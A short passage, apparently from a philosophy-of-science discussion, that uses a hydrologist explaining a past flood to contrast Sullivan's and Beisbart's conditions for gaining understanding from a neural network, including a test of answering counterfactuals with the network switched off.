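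If the hydrologist wants to explain why last year's flood happened, Sullivan would ask what evidence connects the patterns in the network with the causes of floods. Beisbart's conditions are harder to meet. The hydrologist has to be able to state the explanation herself, give reasons for it, and say what would have happened if, for example, the soil had been dry. She can check this by switching the network off and seeing whether she can still answer.
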